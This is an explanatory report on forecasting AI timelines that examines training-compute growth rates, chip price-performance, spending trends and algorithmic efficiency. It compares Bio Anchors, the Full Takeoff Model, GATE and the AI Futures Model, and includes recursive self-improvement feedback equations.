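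Multiplying only the first and third rows gives the computing power devoted to a frontier run, which has grown 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that this is close to the growth of the world's stock of Nvidia chips, at 2.3 times a year. Longer runs help explain how training compute could grow so much faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This accounts for roughly half the gap between g = 1.61 for frontier training and g = 0.92 for chips sold. Runs can't keep lengthening indefinitely, so this contribution will end.

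### What a fixed budget buys

A developer that spends the same amount every year still gets more compute as chips improve. In its analysis of run lengths, Epoch AI estimated that hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The natural logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30, so the compute that a constant budget buys would grow almost exactly as $e^{0.3t}$.

The newer estimate of 1.49 is higher, and 0.3 lies just below the bottom of its interval. Epoch AI calculated the estimate by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, then fitting a trend to the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025. Three years is a short period for a quantity that moves in jumps. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell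 chips.

A comparison over a longer period supports the same average. Nvidia's GB300 (2025) is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 (2016), an average improvement of 1.49 times a year. This comparison covers only two chips, though, and both estimates use peak performance from specification sheets.

Raising the growth rate g from 0.3 to 0.4 brings the milestone in the 100-year example forward from 11.4 years to 9.3. Choosing between the disputed frontier growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year makes much less difference.

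Better chips don't always make compute cheaper to rent. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. A fixed budget would have bought almost a quarter fewer hours on the same chip. The smooth curve $e^{0.3t}$ is at best an average over several years.

### The rest is mostly spending

The fivefold annual growth in compute corresponds to a g of 1.61. Price-performance growth of 0.3 to 0.4 accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of this. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, which adds 1.25. Adding this to 0.40 for better chips gives 1.65, or 5.2 times a year, which is very close to the measured rate. The match is less reliable than it looks because the dashboard doesn't give dates for the cost trend.

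This split is consistent with the split by number of chips, chip speed and run length. Developers pay for more chips and for using them longer, so both count as spending. Faster chips count partly as better value and partly as spending, because they also cost more. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times what a P100 did at launch.

The balance between spending and performance per dollar can shift over shorter periods. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to worldwide spending on AI chips of about \$39 billion in 2023, \$120 billion in 2024 and \$196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. In 2024 spending tripled, while performance per dollar improved by 23%. In 2025 spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, so the improvement in performance per dollar added more to the capacity sold than the increase in spending did. Over the two years, spending accounted for about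 two-thirds of the growth in g.

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown more steadily, at about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports \$156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection. Multiplying the 1.7-fold growth in spending by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar gives about 2.5, which matches the measured growth in chips sold. But capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, so this estimate may not match chip sales as closely in future.

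The leading developers have raised their spending much faster than that. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is roughly quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is roughly tripling. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. Setting g = 0.3 for such a company means assuming that growth this fast stops on the model's start date.

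### Is the fivefold trend still observed?

The trend of fivefold annual growth in AI compute is supported by data up to about the middle of 2025 and is largely an extrapolation after that. Epoch AI acknowledges in its May 2026 article that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. The dashboard's figures point to a similar date. It describes growth by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which the trend, counted from the start of that year, would reach after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2025. Continued to November 2026, the trend would give a factor of more than 50,000.

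Even for 2025, there are few data on the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's table, which ends in September 2025, lists only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranges from $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$. If growth is calculated from two models five years apart, a twofold error in the compute estimate for one of them changes g by 0.14, enough to turn a true annual growth factor of 5 into 4.4 or 5.7.

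Comparing record holders gives somewhat lower rates than the fitted trend. The compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Excluding xAI's models, the latest record holder is GPT-4.5, and growth since GPT-4 falls to a factor of 3.2 a year. Starting from GPT-3 probably understates the trend, because it used nearly three times as much compute as the next largest language model in 2020.

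The models with the most compute were also not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) observes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. The fivefold trend would have implied a factor of 56. For those models, g was below 0.44, closer to the illustrative 0.3 than to 1.61. Better training methods let developers improve performance without larger runs. A timeline model that dates a milestone by the compute in the best available system would therefore have greatly overestimated that compute over this period if it had used the fivefold rate.

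GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. With experiments included, GPT-5 likely took more, since OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025. It also isn't obvious which compute to count as part of a training run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include some of the larger one's compute.

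In September 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, at least for a while, because gains from the new methods would soon require much more compute and OpenAI was adding chips quickly. Public data can't yet confirm that. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026, eight times the largest known run. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If that guess is right and the run dates from mid-2026, the compute used in the largest run has grown about 4 times a year since GPT-3 and a little under 3 times a year since Grok 4.

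## Why do timeline models take compute growth as given?

Many timeline models treat compute growth as exogenous, so neither a breakthrough nor a collapse in investment can change it. The usual reasons, each only partly true, are that compute has a long and measurable trend, that companies order chips and data centers years ahead, that no single developer has much effect on the world's supply, and that a fixed path keeps the model easy to solve.

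### How well the reasons hold up

Epoch AI recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for forecasts of training compute, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. But extrapolations have been wrong in both directions. The trend OpenAI reported in 2018 was far too fast to last, and the best-known model of 2023 assumed growth that was much too slow. Most of the growth in frontier training compute has also come from rising budgets, which companies can revise every year. Chip performance per dollar depends less on any one year's decisions, so treating it as exogenous is easier to justify.

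Lead times fix part of the path of compute growth. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. If AI turns out to be unexpectedly profitable next year, new factories built in response can't add chips until about two years later. Companies can cut back more quickly, since they can stop placing orders at any time.

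Compute growth beyond the orders already placed depends on what earlier investments earn. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argues that investors could in theory scale compute by several orders of magnitude, but that uncertain returns and costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars will lead them to invest in stages. They will deploy products and see what those products earn before deciding whether to invest more. Epoch AI also expects lead times to lengthen as projects grow. Longer lead times make the near future more predictable, but also put more money at stake in each decision about what to build next.

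The claim that one developer barely affects the world's compute supply fits a university lab much better than it fits OpenAI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027. The world's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, which contributes about a factor of 10, and the company's share of that stock grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, which contributes a factor of 4. In terms of g, that is 0.81 + 0.41 = 1.22, so a third of the growth comes from the company's rising share.

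Something similar happened in 2025, when, by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute capacity grew 4.5-fold while the world's tripled, so OpenAI's share grew 1.5-fold. A developer might reasonably take the world's total as given, but its own share depends on how much it bids against other buyers. A share also can't grow this fast for long, since a company that started with 7.5% of the world's compute and grew its share 1.5-fold a year would own all of it in 6.4 years.

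The last reason is convenience, which is a good reason to start with a fixed compute path but isn't evidence that the path is right. With a fixed path, the arrival date follows from one formula with three inputs, and anyone can check how much each input matters. If spending depends on how good AI is, and AI depends on past spending, the modeler has to calculate the two together. If investors also look ahead, today's spending depends on what they expect later, so the modeler has to solve for the whole path at once.

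### Spending depends on success

The main objection to taking compute growth as given is that it depends on how capable AI becomes, which is what the model is meant to predict. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which makes AI better still. Rivalry adds to this, because a developer may buy more chips just to keep up with a competitor.

A small change to the exponential shows how much this can matter. Let the growth rate rise with the amount of compute:

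$$\frac{dc}{dt} = g\,c^{1+b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c(t) = (1 - bgt)^{-1/b}.$$

When b is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. With b = 0.1 (a made-up value), each doubling of compute raises its growth rate by 7%. If the initial growth rate is g = 0.3 per year, compute after three years is 2.57 times its initial level, compared with 2.46 times when b is zero. That difference is hardly worth modeling, but after ten years compute is 35 times its initial level, compared with 20 times when b is zero.

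For a threshold of 100 years of today's flow, the wait falls from 11.4 years to 10.3. If success disappoints investors instead, so that b = −0.1, the wait rises to 12.6 years. Starting from fivefold annual growth, b = 0.1 saves only six months, but that is a sixth of a 3.2-year wait. Feedback builds up with each doubling of compute, so a horizon of a few years isn't short if compute doubles every five months. (The formula also makes compute infinite after $1/(bg)$ years, so it is useless for long forecasts.)

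Feedback also links the growth rate g to the compute threshold Q. If a milestone needs much more compute than expected, the systems built before it will probably earn less, and developers will have less money for chips. A high Q then tends to come with a low g, and both delay the milestone. A forecaster who draws Q and g independently will give too little probability to very early and very late dates.

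### What four models fix and what they let vary

The main compute-based timeline models differ in how much they let respond:

| Model | Set from outside | Responds inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Chip performance per dollar, spending on the largest run, algorithmic progress, threshold | Nothing |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Growth rates of human investment before and after a "wake-up," threshold | Date of the wake-up, hardware and software progress, economic output |
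| *GATE* | Threshold, returns to research, cost of rapid expansion, physical limits | Investment in chips and research, split between training and inference, economic output |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | The leading project's compute and human workforce | Software progress and AI's contribution to it |

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report starts with a probability distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI (AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution) using 2020 algorithms. It then projects how fast algorithmic progress will lower that requirement and how fast the largest training run will grow. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the largest training run meets the requirement, and nothing AI does before then changes either projection.

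A fixed path doesn't have to grow at a constant rate. According to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra wrote the report, Bio Anchors has chip performance per dollar double every 2.5 years, which gives g = 0.28. Growth in spending on the largest run slows to 3% a year once spending reaches about \$200 billion. After that, the run's compute grows at about 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, so the late part of the path is close to $e^{0.3t}$.

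The report's median date was 2050. Even if AI began earning trillions of dollars in 2035, developers in this model would still follow the original schedule for increasing spending on the largest run.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also published by Open Philanthropy, tracks effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar, and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

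Davidson sets the growth of human investment by hand, with one rate before the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential and a higher one after. The wake-up happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of economic tasks, weighted by their value in 2020. After that:

- The labor and capital going into hardware research grow about 17% a year, up from 4%.
- The labor going into software research grows 25% a year, up from 20%.
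- The share of the world's chips used for the largest run triples each year until it reaches a cap.
- Worldwide spending on AI computation doubles about every three years.

The model therefore calculates when spending jumps, but takes the size of the jump as an input. Davidson based the rates on rough precedents, such as wartime munitions production and US defense and space research after the Second World War. He calls these assumptions "hacky" and acknowledges that the model leaves out developers' incentives to invest.

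Hardware and software progress respond to research spending, with diminishing returns. For hardware, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles performance per dollar about five times. Cumulative spending has been growing at about 5% a year, so performance per dollar grows at about 25% a year (5 × 5%).

This part of the model reacts slowly. Suppose annual research spending suddenly starts growing at 17% instead of 5%. The growth rate of cumulative spending barely changes at first, because one year's spending is a small part of the total. Davidson calculates that it takes about eight years to pass 10%. After three years, performance per dollar is only 15% better than it would have been without the jump, but after eight years it is almost three times better. Treating hardware progress as exogenous is therefore a good approximation for a three-year forecast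 but a poor one for an eight-year forecast, even before AI does any of the research.

The larger feedback comes from AI that automates research and other work. Davidson measures "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 years once AI contributes. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, performance per dollar grows at these median rates before AI can automate every cognitive task:

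| Years before full automation | Doubling time of performance per dollar | g (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 2.3 |

A constant rate describes hardware progress well until about five years before the milestone, but poorly after that. The last rows probably exaggerate the change, because new AI starts work immediately in the model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute in training runs to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold.

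The same threshold distribution gives a median date of 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Some of his other changes push the date later.

### What new inputs did to Davidson's date

With Davidson's original settings, the interactive version of the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. An update in early 2025 moved the date to about 2030 by changing two inputs.

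The first change raised the annual growth of effective compute from its original setting of about 2.5-fold to roughly 12-fold, so g rose from 0.92 to 2.48. The new figure was based on newer data from Epoch AI, which showed that physical training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year and algorithms were becoming about 3 times more efficient each year.

The second change lowered the threshold for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. The update assumed that AI systems from 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between 1% and 100% automation, so if AI has already come this far, less additional compute is needed to reach 100%.

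Comparing the model's dates with those from a plain exponential shows how much the model's feedback contributes. The last column below gives the exponential's dates, assuming that compute starts with a training run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 2022 and grows at the stated rate, held constant, until it reaches the requirement.

| Inputs | Date in the model | Date with constant growth |
|---|---|---|
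| Original growth (2.5x), original requirement | 2040 | 2051 |
| New growth (12x), original requirement | late 2034 | 2033 |
| Original growth, new requirement | 2032 | 2042 |
| New growth, new requirement | late 2028 | 2029 |

The lower requirement alone moves the date by eight years, and faster growth alone moves it by a little over five. Together they move it by about eleven years, which is less than the sum because a lower requirement leaves less time for faster growth to have an effect. Growth accounts for roughly three to five of those eleven years, depending on which change is made first.

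The growth figures come from measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgment based on little data. At least half of the shift therefore depends on that judgment.

The model's date is about ten years earlier than the plain exponential's when growth is slow, but the two are within two years of each other when growth is fast. This is probably partly because a shorter wait leaves less time for feedback. A constant rate also ignores both the help from AI and the cap on the largest run's share of the world's chips, and these two errors may cancel.

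The headline date of about 2030 is a mean over three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central) and 2035 (conservative). For all three, the update replaced the interactive model with spreadsheets in which compute follows a preset path. In the central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from 4x a year to 2.5x a year by 2030, because the cost of the largest data centers would otherwise approach a trillion dollars. The stated reason for dropping the feedback was that AI contributes substantially to research only in the last year or so before full automation. So even an update of the best-known endogenous model returned to an exogenous compute path to produce precise yearly figures.

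### GATE

*GATE*, short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model," goes further than Davidson's model by making investment an outcome of the model. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner chooses the allocations that maximize the value of people's consumption over time, counting future consumption for less. When AI can automate more work, chips become a better investment and the planner buys more of them.

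The planner can't expand without limit, because building faster costs more per chip. Let x be the compute added per year as a fraction of installed compute. Relative to the price for a very small expansion, the average cost of each unit is

$$\frac{(1 + ax)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a x},$$

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise. The model uses values of χ above 2. It also assumes that installed compute loses about 30% of its capacity a year to wear and obsolescence, so growth at rate g requires x = g + 0.3. With a = 1 and χ = 3, both chosen only for illustration, a unit of compute costs 1.7 times the base price when g = 0.3, 3.1 times when compute triples each year, and 4.1 times when it grows fivefold.

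These costs can make compute grow smoothly even in a model where spending is endogenous. A planner who learns that AI is more valuable than expected spreads the extra purchases over several years, because buying everything at once would be wasteful. A fixed growth path can therefore be roughly right for a while, even though spending responds to news.

In this model, the largest training run is a running total to which the planner continuously adds compute. The total is the same integral as C(T), except that it counts effective compute used for training. Most of the total comes from recent additions, so it matters little whether they arrive smoothly or in separate runs.

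The model's main weakness is its planner, which has perfect foresight in the basic version, whereas real investors compete and don't know how AI will turn out. This can make investment rise earlier in the model than it would in reality. One optional extension adds uncertainty about how much compute automation needs, and another makes the planner undervalue research that benefits others, but neither represents companies racing each other. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the planner model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings.

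### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, released a new model in December 2025. The model takes the leading AI project's compute as an input, while software progress depends on experiments, human researchers and AI researchers. Fixed percentages of the compute go to training, experiments and running automated coders. The developers considered letting the leading project choose the best split, but this could have made the equations harder to solve.

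AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow as AI developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy, so its model doesn't use a single exponential. The new model also uses a slower growth path than the earlier one. Its median date for a "superhuman coder" is about five years later than before. AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to slower projected growth in compute and workforce, and another to counting the compute that experiments need.

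The slowdown also affects what happens after coding is fully automated. With one set of inputs, the step from an automated coder to superintelligence takes 2.7 years. With inputs that delay the automated coder to about 2040, the same step takes a little over four years, regardless of which of two settings causes the delay. The developers think this is mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then. A model with a constant g would not show this effect, because growth after a milestone would be the same whether it came early or late.

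A preset slowdown can also underestimate compute growth, because the model has no mechanism for AI to design better chips, speed up their production or enlarge the economy that pays for them. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland, one of the developers, uses his own judgment to raise the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from the model's 43% to 60%. This adjustment is large, and it applies to the period when AI is most likely to affect compute growth.

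### When a fixed path is safe

Taking compute growth as given is a reasonable simplification if the forecast ends before new decisions can add much compute. For the world's total, that period is roughly two to three years because of the time it takes to build a chip factory. A single developer's compute can change sooner if the developer outbids others for existing chips, or loses customers and cuts its orders.

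A model should also take compute growth as given only if the actor in it is small. A startup that rents 0.1% of the world's chips can take supply and prices as given, but two leading developers racing each other can't, because each one's purchases affect what the other can buy and wants to buy. Even a single lab's total compute can depend on its own choices, because serving more customers brings in money for more chips. Gan's models leave out this effect.

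Finally, taking compute growth as given requires that the progress a model predicts not change AI revenue or AI-run research much during the forecast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes its compute path from OpenAI's own projection. It states part of this condition by limiting its conclusions to worlds without a "software-only singularity," meaning that AI improves its own software faster and faster without more compute.

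Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 fits these conditions well because it counts models across the whole industry and looks less than two years ahead. The 11.4-year wait at g = 0.3 does not fit them, since investors would have time to react to AI's progress several times. A modeler who isn't sure whether the conditions hold can let g rise or fall with compute, as in the formula with b, and check whether the conclusion still holds. If a small b overturns the conclusion, the model needs to include investment.

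## How do better algorithms change what a compute growth rate implies?

The arrival date depends on algorithms as well as hardware, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters combine this algorithmic progress with hardware growth by projecting effective compute, the quantity that Davidson's model tracks. In the 100-year example with g = 0.3, the wait falls from 11.4 years to 3.5 if efficiency triples every year.

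### Adding the two rates

Write A(t) for algorithmic efficiency and set it to 1 at the start. When A reaches 3, developers need a third as much compute as they did at the start to reach the same level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency this way, as the inverse of the training compute that a given level requires. If efficiency grows at a constant rate a, the flow of effective compute is

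$$A(t)\,c(t) = e^{at} \times e^{gt} = e^{(g+a)t}.$$

The annual growth factors for hardware and algorithms multiply, so their exponents add. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With g = 0.3, the combined exponent is 1.40, which means effective compute grows about fourfold a year. A developer whose hardware grows by only 35% a year therefore gains effective compute about as fast as one whose hardware quadruples every year but whose algorithms don't improve.

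The arrival formula keeps its shape, with g + a in place of g:

$$T = \frac{1}{g+a}\ln\left(1 + \frac{(g+a)\,Q}{c_0}\right).$$

At fivefold hardware growth, the wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.1. The slow case gains far more because its a is nearly four times g, whereas at fivefold growth a is only two-thirds of g. When the slow developer arrives after 3.5 years, it has performed only 6.3 years' worth of physical compute at the starting pace, instead of the 100 years' worth it would have needed without better algorithms.

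This works only if *Q* is the compute the milestone would take with the algorithms available at the start date. If a forecaster estimates *Q* assuming future algorithms and then also adds *a*, they count the same progress twice.

### What old compute is worth

The formula above credits each operation with the efficiency of the day on which developers performed it. Another way to include algorithms is to leave compute in physical units and let the threshold shrink, so that the milestone arrives when C(T) equals Q/A(T):

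$$\frac{c_0}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right) = Q\,e^{-aT}.$$

This is a different model because it applies the latest efficiency to every past operation. The equation has no closed-form solution, so the last row of this table comes from solving it numerically.

| How compute counts toward the threshold | Years at g = 0.3 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 11.4 | 3.2 |
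| Each operation at the efficiency of its own date | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| All past operations at the latest efficiency | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The gap is about eight months at g = 0.3 and two months at fivefold growth. It is longer when hardware grows slowly because old operations, which gain most from the later rate, make up more of the total.

For a running total, crediting each operation at the efficiency of its own date is easier to defend, because repeating an old training run with a better algorithm takes new compute. Old compute does produce things that later methods can use, such as experimental results, generated data and models that respond to further training, so the true figure may be somewhat below 3.5 years. It would be as low as 2.8 years only if all of the old work improved as fast as the newest.

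A shrinking threshold is the right choice when the milestone depends on a single training run. A new run starts with the latest algorithms, so the compute it needs falls to Q/A(T), and earlier operations don't count toward it. Bio Anchors is consistent with this because it compares a falling requirement with the largest run at each date. For the run that takes 20% of all compute for 100 days, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency shortens the wait from 25.0 years to 5.4 at g = 0.3, and from 4.7 years to 2.8 when compute grows fivefold a year.

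Legal thresholds count physical operations, so better algorithms don't change how soon growing compute reaches the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, but they do let developers train more capable models below it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a model trained with just under $10^{25}$ FLOP would match one that needed $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start.

### How fast algorithms improve

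Researchers can't observe a, the rate of algorithmic progress, directly. They usually estimate how capability rises with training compute, compare models from different years, and attribute to algorithms whatever compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity growth in the same way, and in both cases errors in the measured inputs, here training compute, carry over into the result. This matters for recent models because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024.

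Cunningham and colleagues collect four sets of estimates. Ho and co-authors put the gain in pretraining at 3 times a year in 2024, which is the historical basis for the threefold figure. Whitfill and co-authors (2025) looked at the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows pretraining, and found 3.5. Ho's own estimate for the whole process, from February 2026, is 10. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) found that pretraining gains depend on the size of the model, at 1.5 times a year for small ones and 2.5 at the frontier. Here is what each would do to the 100-year example:

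| Estimate | Gain per year | a | Years at g = 0.3 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.5 | 0.41 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Gundlach, frontier models | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Ho (2024), pretraining | 3 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Whitfill, whole process | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10 | 2.30 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When hardware growth is slow, the choice of estimate moves the date by four years and matters more than the choice between g = 0.3 and g = 0.4.

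The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Another simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues report that this time has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. But this measures how much faster developers can match an old model. When a system nobody has built yet will arrive depends on how much compute new methods save at the frontier, and that rate may differ.

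### Why g and a may move together

Adding g and a is always valid, but changing one while holding the other fixed is a much stronger assumption. The 3.5-year result relies on this assumption because it combines hardware growth of 35% a year with an efficiency gain that researchers measured while training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

One reason for doubt is that some algorithms pay off only at large scale, as the findings by Gundlach and co-authors suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which effective compute is

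$$\min(A, c) \times c.$$

Once efficiency has overtaken compute, further algorithmic discoveries add nothing until hardware catches up. Suppose both start at 1 and efficiency triples each year. If hardware grows fivefold each year, compute stays ahead, the model reduces to A × c, and the wait is still 2.1 years. At g = 0.3, efficiency overtakes compute immediately. Effective compute then grows as $c^2$, at a rate of 0.6 instead of 1.40, and the wait is 6.9 years instead of 3.5. Because effective compute in this case depends only on hardware, it would stop growing if hardware did.

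A more hopeful explanation of the same data is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. If compute were scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and might find them.

Research also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the other 90% going to experiments. If developers have fewer chips for experiments, they will probably discover less. A standard equation from growth economics, due to Charles Jones (1995), makes this precise. With research compute as the only input, it becomes

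$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, c^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here δ is a constant and λ is the research elasticity, the power to which research compute is raised to give research speed. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of $\delta c^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$, which stays constant only if the rise in $c^\lambda$ offsets the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. That happens when λg = βa, so in the long run

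$$a = \frac{\lambda g}{\beta}.$$

Suppose algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, starting from fivefold hardware growth (g = 1.61) and threefold efficiency gains (a = 1.10). Cutting g to 0.3 would eventually cut a to 0.20, and the milestone in the 100-year example would arrive after 7.8 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because a wouldn't fall at once and research depends on people as well as chips. For the slow case, an estimate between 3.5 and 7.8 years is fairer than either endpoint.

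### When AI does the research

The same equation behaves quite differently once AI can do the work of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from Jones's equation with research labor L in place of compute. He then supposes that AI supplies all the labor. Doubling the compute doubles the number of AI researchers a developer can run, and so does doubling their efficiency, which gives L = cA. Putting this into the equation yields

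$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(cA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta\, c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Efficiency now affects its own growth in two ways: past discoveries change how hard the next one is, and better AI does more research. With compute held constant, its growth depends on the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, growth is faster than exponential.

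Small differences in r soon have large effects. Suppose efficiency initially grows at the threefold annual rate (a = 1.10). After three years it has risen 13-fold with r = 0.8, 27-fold with r = 1 and 217-fold with r = 1.2. The curve for r = 1.2 goes to infinity after 4.6 years. In the 100-year example with g = 0.3, the milestone arrives after 4.2, 3.5 and 2.8 years respectively, ignoring the extra research that growing compute would make possible.

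If λ is smaller than β and compute keeps growing, feedback permanently raises the long-run rate of algorithmic growth from λg/β to a = λg/(β − λ), but the rate does not keep rising forever. With the made-up values λ = 1/2 and β = 1, algorithmic growth doubles from g/2 to g.

Ord doubts that the infinite curve describes anything real, mainly because each trip around the loop, in which AI improves the next AI, takes time. He calls this time the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit before any date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite, however large the gains per trip.

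In a toy example from Ray Solomonoff (1985), computers speed up their own designers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed rises 16-fold in the first 3.75 years and then grows exponentially by a factor of 16 a year. A model may therefore need a rising growth rate only for the transition from one constant rate to a much higher one, which would hold until progress slows for lack of further improvements to find.

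Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. If the monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points each month, efficiency grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with t in months. A forecaster can't tell from a few observations of a rising rate which kind of curve to extrapolate.

Ord's equation is limited as a way to date a milestone because it assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true anywhere. It also describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, since A measures how efficiently AI does a given job. But Ord points out that an AI with unlimited effective compute might still do badly at tasks where nobody can check its answers automatically.

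### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. They follow one improvement around the loop and multiply three numbers:

- The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, which gives 1.
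- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for each unit increase in the logarithm of effective compute. A doubling adds about 4.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research is the gain in research effort from one more point. Hardly any data exist.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

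To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was roughly zero, so the increase works out at 9% a point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite a survey of technical workers whose upper end is a twofold gain, which would give only about 4% a point.

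The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is, because the 15% depends on the disputed rate a. If Ho's tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and the bar would drop to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would clear. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the bar again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

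In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of the missing number more directly. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems and had a separate AI write the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At a research elasticity of 1/2, having 2.3 times the experimental compute would speed up research by about 50%.

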